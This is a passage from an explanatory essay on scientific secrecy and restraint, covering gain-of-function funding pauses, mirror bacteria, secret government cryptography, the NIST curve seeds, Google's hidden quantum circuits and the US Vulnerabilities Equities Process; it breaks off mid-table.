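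Critics doubted that an agency could police research it wanted to fund. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* is based on documents that the campaign group obtained in a lawsuit. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University and a critic of gain-of-function research, thought the documents showed why past policies had failed and called for independent oversight.

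The gap for privately funded research mattered in October 2022, when scientists at Boston University reported making a hybrid of two strains of the Covid-19 virus. NIH asked why it had not heard about the experiment beforehand. The university answered that it had used its own money and had no duty to tell NIH, though the scientists had used tools developed with NIH grants.

### A policy replaced the day before it began

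The pandemic made this argument much more bitter. Some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, where American money had supported experiments on bat coronaviruses, while others think the evidence points to infected animals. In May 2024 the White House issued new rules that would send more studies to special review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, gave the rules an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that they were clearer than the old guidance but the government would tell the public too little. West and Bohn's *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (2025) lists seven countries, including China and Russia, where the rules barred federal funding for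 the riskiest work.

Universities had prepared for these rules to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy and called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) argued that researchers had evaded earlier policies by interpreting them subjectively, and promised stronger enforcement.

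The 120-day deadline passed in early September with no new policy. Nickels, who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing it. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

### Which projects stopped

Unlike the policy, the suspensions came quickly. In June 2025, NIH announced in *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* that it would terminate some foreign projects and suspend the others that met the order's definition. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reported that scientists had until 30 June to notify NIH if any of their other work qualified.

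NIH officials disagreed about how long the list should be. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute first listed every project that could meet the definition, then removed those they judged not dangerous. NIH's leaders considered the removals improper. In a statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency said its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

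More than 40 awards were on hold by late July. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, found that at least 22 of them were related to tuberculosis and reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so most people who worried about engineered pandemics did not have it in mind. Memoli's approach reduced the risk of missing a dangerous project, but it also stopped a good deal of ordinary research.

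### The rules in late 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces four earlier policies from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Some of those worked from lists of pathogens. The new one starts from what an experiment might produce. It names seven outcomes:

- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
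- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of these outcomes and could also seriously damage public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The second condition is meant to keep harmless experiments out of the ban.

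| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Banned |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Allowed if an independent board's review finds that it does not fall under the ban |
| Work involving countries or institutions of concern | Banned |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and of local oversight |

Scientists must attest in writing whether their proposals fall under these definitions, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If an experiment turns out to meet the definition, its leader must stop it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Scientists or universities that violate the policy can lose their current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

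These penalties are much stronger than anything behind the 1974 letter, but most of them still depend on federal money. The policy requires a university with federal life sciences funding to report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year, but only encourages laboratories without such funding to adopt similar procedures. The government acknowledges that a complete ban would need a new law. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent review agency. The policy also does not cover most purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, though it applies once somebody proposes to make one.

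The new system was not fully working by late 2026. The government had until 18 October to set up the review board and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance, although another passage in the policy allows 180 days for guidance, which would run into January 2027. NIH promised in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) to keep the flagged projects paused until it had its own requirements in place. Harvard Medical School's list in late November included no such requirements and still advised researchers to watch for them. About 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis and some on antibodies, had therefore been on hold for more than a year, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

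### Stopping before the capability exists

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but living things mostly use only one. Their proteins contain left-handed amino acids and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the reversed forms of all these molecules. Nobody can yet build a mirror cell, but chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

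In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Immune systems recognize invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop it. The scientists thought the ability to make one was at least ten years away. They did not object to work on mirror-image molecules. Kate Adamala, one of the signatories, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

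Scientists discussed the warning at further meetings, including one in Paris in June 2025. The American policy of July 2026 barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to the first of its seven outcomes. As of September, according to 虎嗅网, no government had banned the work by law, and scientists disagreed about whether a funding ban made sense yet.

Stopping at this early stage is relatively easy, because hardly anybody has a project, product or career that depends on mirror bacteria. But two years of restraint is weak evidence that the agreement will hold, since nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in that time. Biologists are also trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts, for unrelated reasons. If they succeed, they will have solved much of the problem of building a mirror cell too, and the agreement will be harder to keep.

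### Prevented, delayed or moved?

| Pause | Duration | Who had to comply | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 to February 1975; NIH guidelines followed in 1976 | Volunteers | Resumed with graded precautions |
| H5N1 | January 2012 to January 2013, longer with American funding | Volunteers | Resumed; the disputed papers were already in print |
| Influenza, SARS and MERS | October 2014 to December 2017 | Recipients of federal funding | NIH exempted 10 of 21 projects; bird flu work won approval again by 2019 |
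| Gain-of-function, second pause | Since mid-2025 | Recipients of federal funding | About 40 NIH projects still on hold |
| Mirror bacteria | Since December 2024 | Volunteers; also recipients of federal funding since July 2026 | Nobody can yet build one |

The best-supported effect of the pauses is delay. Recombinant DNA research resumed within about two years, and bird flu research within about five. The first delay was useful because scientists spent it working out precautions. The three-year pause that began in 2014 produced a review panel, but the panel then considered hardly any projects.

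It is harder to tell whether the pauses permanently prevented any experiments. Some of the 11 projects that NIH did not exempt may never have resumed, and some scientists may have avoided the field because they could not rely on funding. Nobody would have a record of an experiment that a scientist decided not to propose. There is also little evidence that research moved elsewhere. The Boston University case shows that a laboratory could do contested work with its own money, but it does not show that the laboratory did so to avoid review. Until the July 2026 policy, the government had no general requirement for universities to report such work, so it would probably have missed most cases.

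Whether a delay is justified depends on how likely an accident is, and published estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, used past laboratory infections to estimate that a year of work on a dangerous, transmissible flu virus in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplied by the possible deaths, that gave an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million people per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that his own laboratory's precautions made the risk far smaller, less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, but Fouchier's requires nearly every safeguard to work as designed, and the accidents of 2014 happened at well-funded federal laboratories. It seems reasonable to demand a strong case for the few experiments that could create a pandemic virus.

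That argument does not extend to much of what NIH has stopped since 2025. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organizations that the suspensions were hampering the development of treatments and diagnostics (ASM, 2025). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP a year later that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to "detect, prevent, and treat illness". Virologists also argue that they need to know which changes make a virus dangerous to recognize those changes in nature. The case about lost research is stronger for the tuberculosis projects than it was for bird flu, because the benefits are easier to see and a pandemic is much harder to imagine.

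Some supporters of tighter rules are uneasy too. Lipsitch cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. After the full policy came out, he said that in practice it could be anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Almost any work on a pathogen might involve one of the seven outcomes, so the policy's reach depends largely on how the new board interprets "significant negative societal consequences". If the board reads the phrase as broadly as Memoli read the order, universities may stop proposing useful experiments that nobody meant to ban.

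## What did secret cryptography achieve before outsiders found the same results?

Unlike the biologists who stopped doing experiments when they joined a moratorium, government cryptographers kept working and told almost nobody what they had found. In Britain, they invented a method that now protects online payments, then filed it away. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) and IBM used a secret method of attack to strengthen a cipher before publishing it. Academics found both methods independently, though one took them about sixteen years.

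### Encryption without a shared key

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key for scrambling and unscrambling them. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh describes banks sending vetted riders with padlocked briefcases to deliver the coming week's keys, and American officials shipping tons of keys around the world. A courier might sell a key, and the cost grew with every new correspondent.

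Public-key encryption makes the courier unnecessary. The receiver creates two matching keys, makes one public and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key will unscramble it. Singh compares the public key to an open padlock that anyone can snap shut but only the receiver can open.

James Ellis worked for GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that everyone, himself included, thought secure communication was impossible unless the two sides already shared a secret. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report on protecting phone calls. The receiver would add noise to the line and then subtract it, which an eavesdropper could not do. Ellis saw that this worked because the receiver took part in the scrambling.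 One night in bed he wondered whether the same could be done with ordinary encryption, and within minutes he had proved that it could, at least in principle.

His argument, which he wrote up in January 1970, uses three enormous tables of numbers. The enemy may have copies of all three.

1. The receiver picks a secret number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the resulting entry, x, to the sender.
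2. The sender looks up x together with the message in the second table and sends back the entry, z.
3. The receiver looks up z together with k in the third table, whose author has filled it in so that the answer is always the message.

If the tables are large and random enough, an enemy cannot work backwards from x to k, and without k the third table is no help. Nobody could build tables that large, but the argument proved that the idea was logically possible, so it was worth looking for a calculation that would do the same job.

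Ellis was weak in number theory and left that search to others. Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after abandoning a doctorate in the subject. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, about six weeks after Cocks started, his mentor described the problem to him one afternoon, and he had the basis of a solution by the next day. He thinks it helped that he didn't know how many colleagues had already failed.

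The encryption scheme in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. The scheme also works with tiny primes, but it is not secure with them. Below, "mod 35" means the remainder after division by 35.

1. The receiver chooses the primes p = 5 and q = 7 and publishes only their product, n = 35.
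2. The sender wants to send the number 2. She raises it to the power n and transmits 2^35 mod 35, which is 18.
3. The receiver finds a number p′ for which p × p′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by q − 1. Since 5 × 5 = 25 = 4 × 6 + 1, p′ is 5. In the same way 7 × 3 = 21 = 5 × 4 + 1, so q′ is 3.
4. The receiver calculates 18^5 mod 7 = 2 and 18^3 mod 5 = 2. The only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2, which is the message.

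The decoding works because of a theorem about primes, which implies that raising a number to a power one more than a multiple of 6 does not change its remainder on division by 7. The sender raised the message to the power 5 × 7, and the receiver raised the result to the power 5. Both 7 and 5 × 5 are one more than a multiple of 6, so the final number has the same remainder as the original message.

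An eavesdropper who knows 35 and 18 has to factor 35, which is easy. But Cocks estimated that the work grows roughly with the fourth root of n, which comes to about 10^25 steps for a 100-digit number. Faster factoring methods have appeared since, so users now choose longer numbers.

Malcolm Williamson, a friend of Cocks's since childhood and a colleague at GCHQ, wrote up another scheme in January 1974, which took three transmissions to deliver a message. He later devised a simpler scheme that lets two people create a shared key in public. For example, both people know the numbers 3 and 17. One secretly picks 4 and sends 3^4 mod 17 = 13. The other secretly picks 7 and sends 3^7 mod 17 = 11. Each then raises the number received to his or her own secret power and takes the remainder on division by 17. Since 11^4 and 13^7 both leave 4, they now share 4 as a key, though neither has sent it.

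### Why GCHQ did not use it

In his history, Ellis says the research was meant to help the armed forces, which struggled to manage huge quantities of keys. He does not explain why GCHQ didn't use public-key encryption, and he declined to discuss applications or evaluate the work. To replace couriers, the method had to be cheaper, and according to Cocks it wasn't. Cocks told Chalkdust that GCHQ thought seriously about building it, but that it would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow.

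In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. He thought special equipment could reach the speed of a telegraph and that existing technology was good enough. He was more worried about the lack of a mathematical proof that the method was secure, though he admitted that nobody had such a proof for ordinary ciphers either.

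Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, argues that secrecy kept these doubts alive. Williamson wrote that he needed somebody who knew more number theory and that he did not understand the new research on how hard calculations can be. A university mathematician could have asked the best people in the world. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ never understood what it had, because soldiers rarely need to talk to strangers. He is probably right about digital signatures, which let anybody check who wrote a message. The British did not think of them. But he also writes that the British did not see the method as a way to solve the problem of distributing keys, and both Ellis and Cocks say that was its purpose.

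Cost seems the best explanation for the decision in the 1970s, but it does not explain why GCHQ did so little as computers became cheaper. Campbell reports that American engineers who designed equipment to verify arms control treaties learned of digital signatures from *Scientific American*. By 1986 they had put a published version of Cocks's scheme into sealed boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. GCHQ had shared Cocks's work with its intelligence allies, but not with these engineers.

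### How long the lead lasted

| Idea | Written up in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Scheme based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman (RSA), April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

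The last gap is misleadingly short, because Williamson thought of the key exchange well before he wrote it up. None of the five outsiders knew about the British work. They took longer than GCHQ to see that the idea was possible, but they had a practical scheme less than a year after Diffie and Hellman published it, while GCHQ needed almost four years for the same step.

In October 1976 the NSA official Andrew Arenth wrote in a memorandum that non-secret encryption was no longer secret. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history from the NSA's historical centre, quotes the memorandum and a 1979 article by the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler. Kibler expected better commercial devices to make foreign messages harder to read. He worried even more that the world was learning ideas which "(as we suppose)" only the agency had known.

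GCHQ kept its own work secret for another two decades. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 and asked how he had come to invent the method, Ellis replied, "that is what you did". According to Singh, GCHQ was about to announce the work in 1987 but grew cautious and held back after the *Spycatcher* affair. It announced the work in December 1997, a month after Ellis died, partly because Cocks was due to give a talk on a related subject and expected awkward questions.

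By then GCHQ had difficulty proving its claim. It posted retyped papers online but would not produce the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that this was "thoroughly unsatisfactory", because nobody could check the dates or the wording. Diffie and other experts believed the claim anyway. The Register's *GCHQ* reports that the agency released two of Ellis's 1970 papers in 2016.

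Ellis wrote in his history that cryptography is worth most when potential enemies know least about it, which is true of many codebreaking methods but is a poor argument for hiding public-key encryption. Public-key encryption is secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, as Cocks pointed out in his note, and it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Secrecy may have given GCHQ a few extra years in which foreign governments and companies used weaker equipment, but it is hard to see any other benefit.

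### The attack that IBM and the NSA kept to themselves

A secret method of breaking ciphers loses value once designers learn to defend against it. IBM had such a method by 1974, while it was designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The American government adopted DES in 1977 for its unclassified data, and banks around the world came to use it.

DES scrambles 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. In each round it combines the data with part of the key and passes the result through eight small tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. IBM published the tables but not the reasons for choosing them. The NSA had advised on the design, so critics suspected the agency of hiding a weakness that only it could exploit. Bomgardner mentions that Diffie was one of them.

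The secret method, now known as differential cryptanalysis, compares pairs of messages. An attacker persuades the user to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the difference changes from round to round. The key does not hide this difference. If a cipher adds the same key bits to both messages, the difference between them stays the same:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Only the S-boxes make the difference unpredictable, and they do so imperfectly. If one difference produces another more often than it would by chance, the attacker can follow it through the cipher, find the pairs that behaved as expected, and use them to deduce bits of the key.

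Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published the method in 1990. It broke several other ciphers easily, but DES resisted it suspiciously well. In their best pattern, a difference between two inputs enters three neighbouring S-boxes and disappears, with probability (14 × 8 × 10) / 64³, or about 1 in 234. The pattern has to occur six times to get through the full cipher, and 234^6 is about 2^47. The attacker therefore needs the user to encrypt about 140 trillion chosen blocks, more than a thousand terabytes. When Biham and Shamir filled the S-boxes with random numbers instead, they needed only about two million blocks.

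Don Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team, confirmed in 1994 that this was deliberate and published the design rules in an IBM research journal. One rule was that a given difference going into an S-box could produce any particular difference coming out at most 8 times in 32. Others ensured that a difference could vanish only if it entered at least three neighbouring S-boxes. Coppersmith explained that IBM had kept the rules secret after discussions with the NSA because they would have revealed the attack, which worked on many other ciphers. The NSA apparently knew of the attack already.

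So the suspicious tables had protected the public for about sixteen years, and nobody outside could tell. The critics were partly right, though, because DES has a key of only 56 bits. A Senate inquiry found in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that this was enough. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days by trying possible keys. The NSA had helped to fix a weakness that other experts might discover, but it had accepted a key short enough for a rich organization to find.

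The insiders' silence also left other designers unable to defend against an attack they had never heard of. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir broke it with far less data than they needed to break DES. The insiders themselves probably didn't know about linear cryptanalysis, since the S-boxes in DES have no special resistance to it. The Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui found this attack on DES in 1993, and it needs somewhat less data than Biham and Shamir's.

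### When the NSA asked to read papers first

By the late 1970s, university researchers were publishing results that the NSA would have preferred to keep secret. In 1977 one of its employees wrote privately to a professional society to warn that cryptographers might be breaking export laws. The following year the government placed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests.

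Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. At his urging, the American Council on Education assembled a group of academics and officials. In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review, in which authors would send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes and a committee would advise on disputes, but authors could ignore both the requests and the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

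The arrangement resembled Gregory Breit's censorship of fission papers in 1940, but the NSA had few of Breit's advantages. There was no war, researchers could publish in many journals and conferences, including several abroad, and many cryptographers distrusted the agency. Some did submit papers for review, and the NSA rarely objected.

In one well-known case, Xerox submitted a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle, another inventor of public-key methods, and agreed not to publish it when the NSA objected. One of the paper's reviewers thought this was wrong and passed a copy to programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet in July 1989. The review scheme seems to have faded away without a formal end. American authors had little reason to keep asking permission when colleagues in Israel or Japan could publish the same result.

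### Twenty-six years of suspicion about a clock

In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves, equations that support a more compact kind of public-key cryptography. Each curve of the most widely used type came with a "seed", a long number from which anyone could recalculate part of the equation. The NSA had supplied the seeds but, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, did not explain where they came from.

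Recalculating a curve from its seed shows that nobody chose the curve directly, but someone could still have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a hidden weakness. People had reason to wonder, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, because the NSA had put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. The best available account of the seeds was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had made them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording.

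In October 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The seed of P-256, for example, was the 1,842nd that the program tried after starting on 16 August 1997.

The discovery rules out an attack that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017, in which the NSA could have planted a rare weakness if it was free to choose among about 2^70 seeds. Valsorda calculates that the clock limited the NSA to barely 2^30 choices, even if it could pick any second in two years. The program also accepted about as many seeds again that the NSA never published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped them.

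Experts already mostly trusted the curves, so the practical damage was limited. Still, Valsorda thinks the speculation harmed confidence in sound cryptography, and the NSA would have lost almost nothing by publishing the starting times. Explaining the DES tables would have revealed a powerful attack, but the agency was just as silent about the curves, where it apparently had nothing to protect. Outsiders saw unexplained numbers from the NSA in all three standards. The DES tables made a cipher stronger, the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG hid a backdoor, and the curve seeds were harmless.

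### Proving an attack exists without revealing it

In March 2026 Google's quantum computing group tried to keep a dangerous result secret without asking people to trust its claim. Large quantum computers, which nobody has yet built, could break elliptic curve cryptography. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break the curve that protects Bitcoin in about nine minutes. Earlier estimates called for nearly 20 times as many qubits.

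The group published these numbers so that users would hurry to replace the vulnerable systems, but it withheld the circuits, which are the step-by-step instructions for the attack. Babbush and Neven (2026) write in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that they consulted the US government before publishing. Security researchers often keep a software flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, and Babbush and colleagues argued that a flaw in a widely used standard justifies a longer delay because the standard may take years to replace. In 1940, by contrast, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls kept their uranium estimate itself secret.

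Google supported its numbers by publishing a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a statement is true without revealing why. Shamir had helped develop practical versions of such proofs in the 1980s. In 1987 the US Army had his patent application on one of them declared secret, although he and his colleagues had already presented the work in public. The government soon lifted the secrecy order.

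Google's proof covers the most expensive step of the attack, adding two points on the curve. It works roughly like this:

1. The group publishes a hash of its secret circuit. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that anyone can compare with the original but nobody can turn back into it.
2. A program derives 9,000 test inputs from the circuit itself, so that the group cannot pick easy ones.
3. The program checks that the circuit has the claimed size and gives the right answer to every test.
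4. The group publishes a proof that the program ran correctly, without the circuit.

A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have a 0.99^9000 chance of passing all 9,000 tests, or about 5 in 10^40. One that failed on 0.1% would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, and a cheat could keep making trivial changes to it until it passed. That hardly matters, because the attack only requires the circuit to be right on most inputs.

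The mathematics held up, but Google's software had bugs. In April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described how the security company had used them to forge a proof of an even better circuit. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, reports that the forged circuit supposedly needed none of the computationally demanding operations that the real attack depends on. Google fixed the bugs, which did not invalidate its scientific result.

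The secret lasted 63 days, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published his own circuits with full details on 2 June. His most compact circuit used 1,192 error-corrected qubits, compared with Google's 1,175, and about 10% fewer resource-intensive operations. Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, but Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, congratulated Schrottenloher on being the first to match them.

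According to Ivezic, Gidney conceded that the experiment had failed and concluded, "We should just publish openly." The group had already published the central technique in an October 2025 paper. Announcing a solution while hiding it also drew attention to the problem, revealed to rivals that a better answer existed, and showed anybody willing to use force whom to threaten. A better proof would not have helped with any of this, because it could show that Google had the circuits but could not stop others from looking for them.

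Nobody lost much during those two months, since the best quantum computers in mid-2026 had fewer than 100 error-corrected qubits. The method would suit cases where outsiders need to know that a danger is real but are unlikely to find it themselves. It would also have settled Field's complaint about GCHQ, though a hash alone would have been enough. If Cocks could have printed a hash of his note in a newspaper in 1973, GCHQ could have proved 24 years later that the note was unchanged.

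A hash protects a secret only if the secret is hard to guess. *AI company finds weakness in future cybersecurity* (Ilanko, 2026) explains that in November 2026 Anthropic privately briefed cryptographers on a quantum attack its AI had found against newer encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. One of the people briefed, Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash of the title of the paper on the attack so that he could later prove he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that Michael DeBono had two AI models generate plausible titles until one title matched the hash. Guessing would not have worked if Hoskinson had added a long random number to the title before hashing it.

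## Who decides whether a government keeps or discloses a software flaw?

Intelligence agencies also collect flaws in ordinary software. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so called because they have had zero days to do so. An agency that finds one in a popular phone can use it to read a foreign general's messages. But its own country's hospitals, banks and officials often use the same phone, and they stay exposed for as long as the agency keeps the flaw secret. The NSA was able to help strengthen the DES cipher without explaining why, but it can't do the same for a flaw in Windows, because only Microsoft can fix Windows, and the fix also protects the foreign general.

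U.S. officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to keep a software flaw secret or disclose it. In U.S. government usage, "equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a decision.

### How the board decides

The government set up the process in 2010 and kept it classified until 2014. The current charter dates from November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links its publication to demands for openness after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools. The process works roughly like this:

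1. An agency that learns of a new, non-public flaw sends a description to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether the decision affects them and whether they agree.
3. If they disagree, their experts confer. If that fails, the Equities Review Board votes.
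4. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw has seven business days to tell the software's maker. If the decision is to keep it, the board looks at it again a year later, or sooner if criminals or foreign governments start using it.

The board's members come from ten departments and agencies, and none come from outside the government. Some, such as the CIA and the Department of Defense (which includes the NSA), mostly want to use flaws. Others, such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, have more reason to want them fixed.

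The charter asks the board to consider how many people rely on the product, how badly an attacker could hurt them, how likely someone else is to discover or acquire the flaw, and whether the maker would fix it and users would install the fix. The board weighs these against how useful the flaw is for intelligence, military operations or police work, whether another method would do, and whether disclosure would reveal how an agency operates. It also considers relations with companies and allies. Disclosure is the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, but the charter gives no formula for weighing these factors.

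Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that there is a reliable formula for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. In Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, she says that even Microsoft struggles to work out how many medical devices and bank machines contain a given piece of its code.

The largest exception covers flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government on similar terms. The agency must report these to the board's chair, but the board doesn't review them. Exempting purchased flaws seems backwards, because a seller usually wants such an agreement so it can sell the same flaw to other customers. The exempt flaws are therefore the ones that other buyers are most likely to have.

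### What the public knows about its decisions

The process was barely used in its first few years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it held, using its own procedure, and it did not bring them to the National Security Council. The government revealed the process in 2014 to rebut a report that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw for two years and exploited it.

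Since then the government has said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. A few disclosures are public. In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had reported a critical flaw in Windows 10 to Microsoft. *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains* (Loomis and Scott, 2021) describes this as unusual. The charter put the White House cybersecurity coordinator in charge of the process, but the administration abolished that post in 2018, according to *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*.

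A law passed in 2019 requires an annual report to Congress with a short public appendix. The only appendix to have become public seems to be the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 flaws, including 29 new submissions and 10 it had kept in earlier years. The law also calls for the number of disclosed flaws that the software's makers had fixed, but the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. The appendix does not give the number of flaws kept.

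If the 29 new flaws were 90% of the submissions in 2023, the board kept only about three that year, and a board that keeps three flaws a year can't go on releasing ten old ones every year. Either 2023 was unusual, or the 90% includes flaws that the board first kept and disclosed later, or the 90% claim no longer held. One year's numbers aren't enough to tell which, and they leave out the exempt flaws.

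Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, made the best-known outside estimate of the stockpile. He had expected hundreds of flaws, but in 2016 he concluded with "moderate confidence" that the NSA held only dozens, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016).

### How often do others find the same flaw?

Keeping a flaw is much easier to defend if nobody else is likely to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, covers 207 flaws from 2002 to 2016. It estimates that a flaw lasts 6.9 years on average and has a 5.7% chance each year of being discovered by others. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that the researchers did not name who supplied the flaws and that more than half of the flaws were still unknown to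 the public. According to findings quoted by the blogger Durusau, a quarter of the flaws lasted less than about a year and a half, a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, and no characteristic of a flaw predicted how long it would last.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got a higher figure from public records. They examined 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that 12.7% had a second, independent discoverer. Their estimates for rediscovery within a year ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Their first version, published that July, had higher rates for the two browsers, partly because it counted repeat reports filed by Google's testing software.

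If a flaw has the same chance r of being rediscovered each year, its chance of being rediscovered within t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t. The last column below assumes a stockpile of 50 flaws, in line with Healey's estimate.

| Annual rate | Basis | Chance of rediscovery within 6.9 years | Flaws found by others each year, out of 50 |
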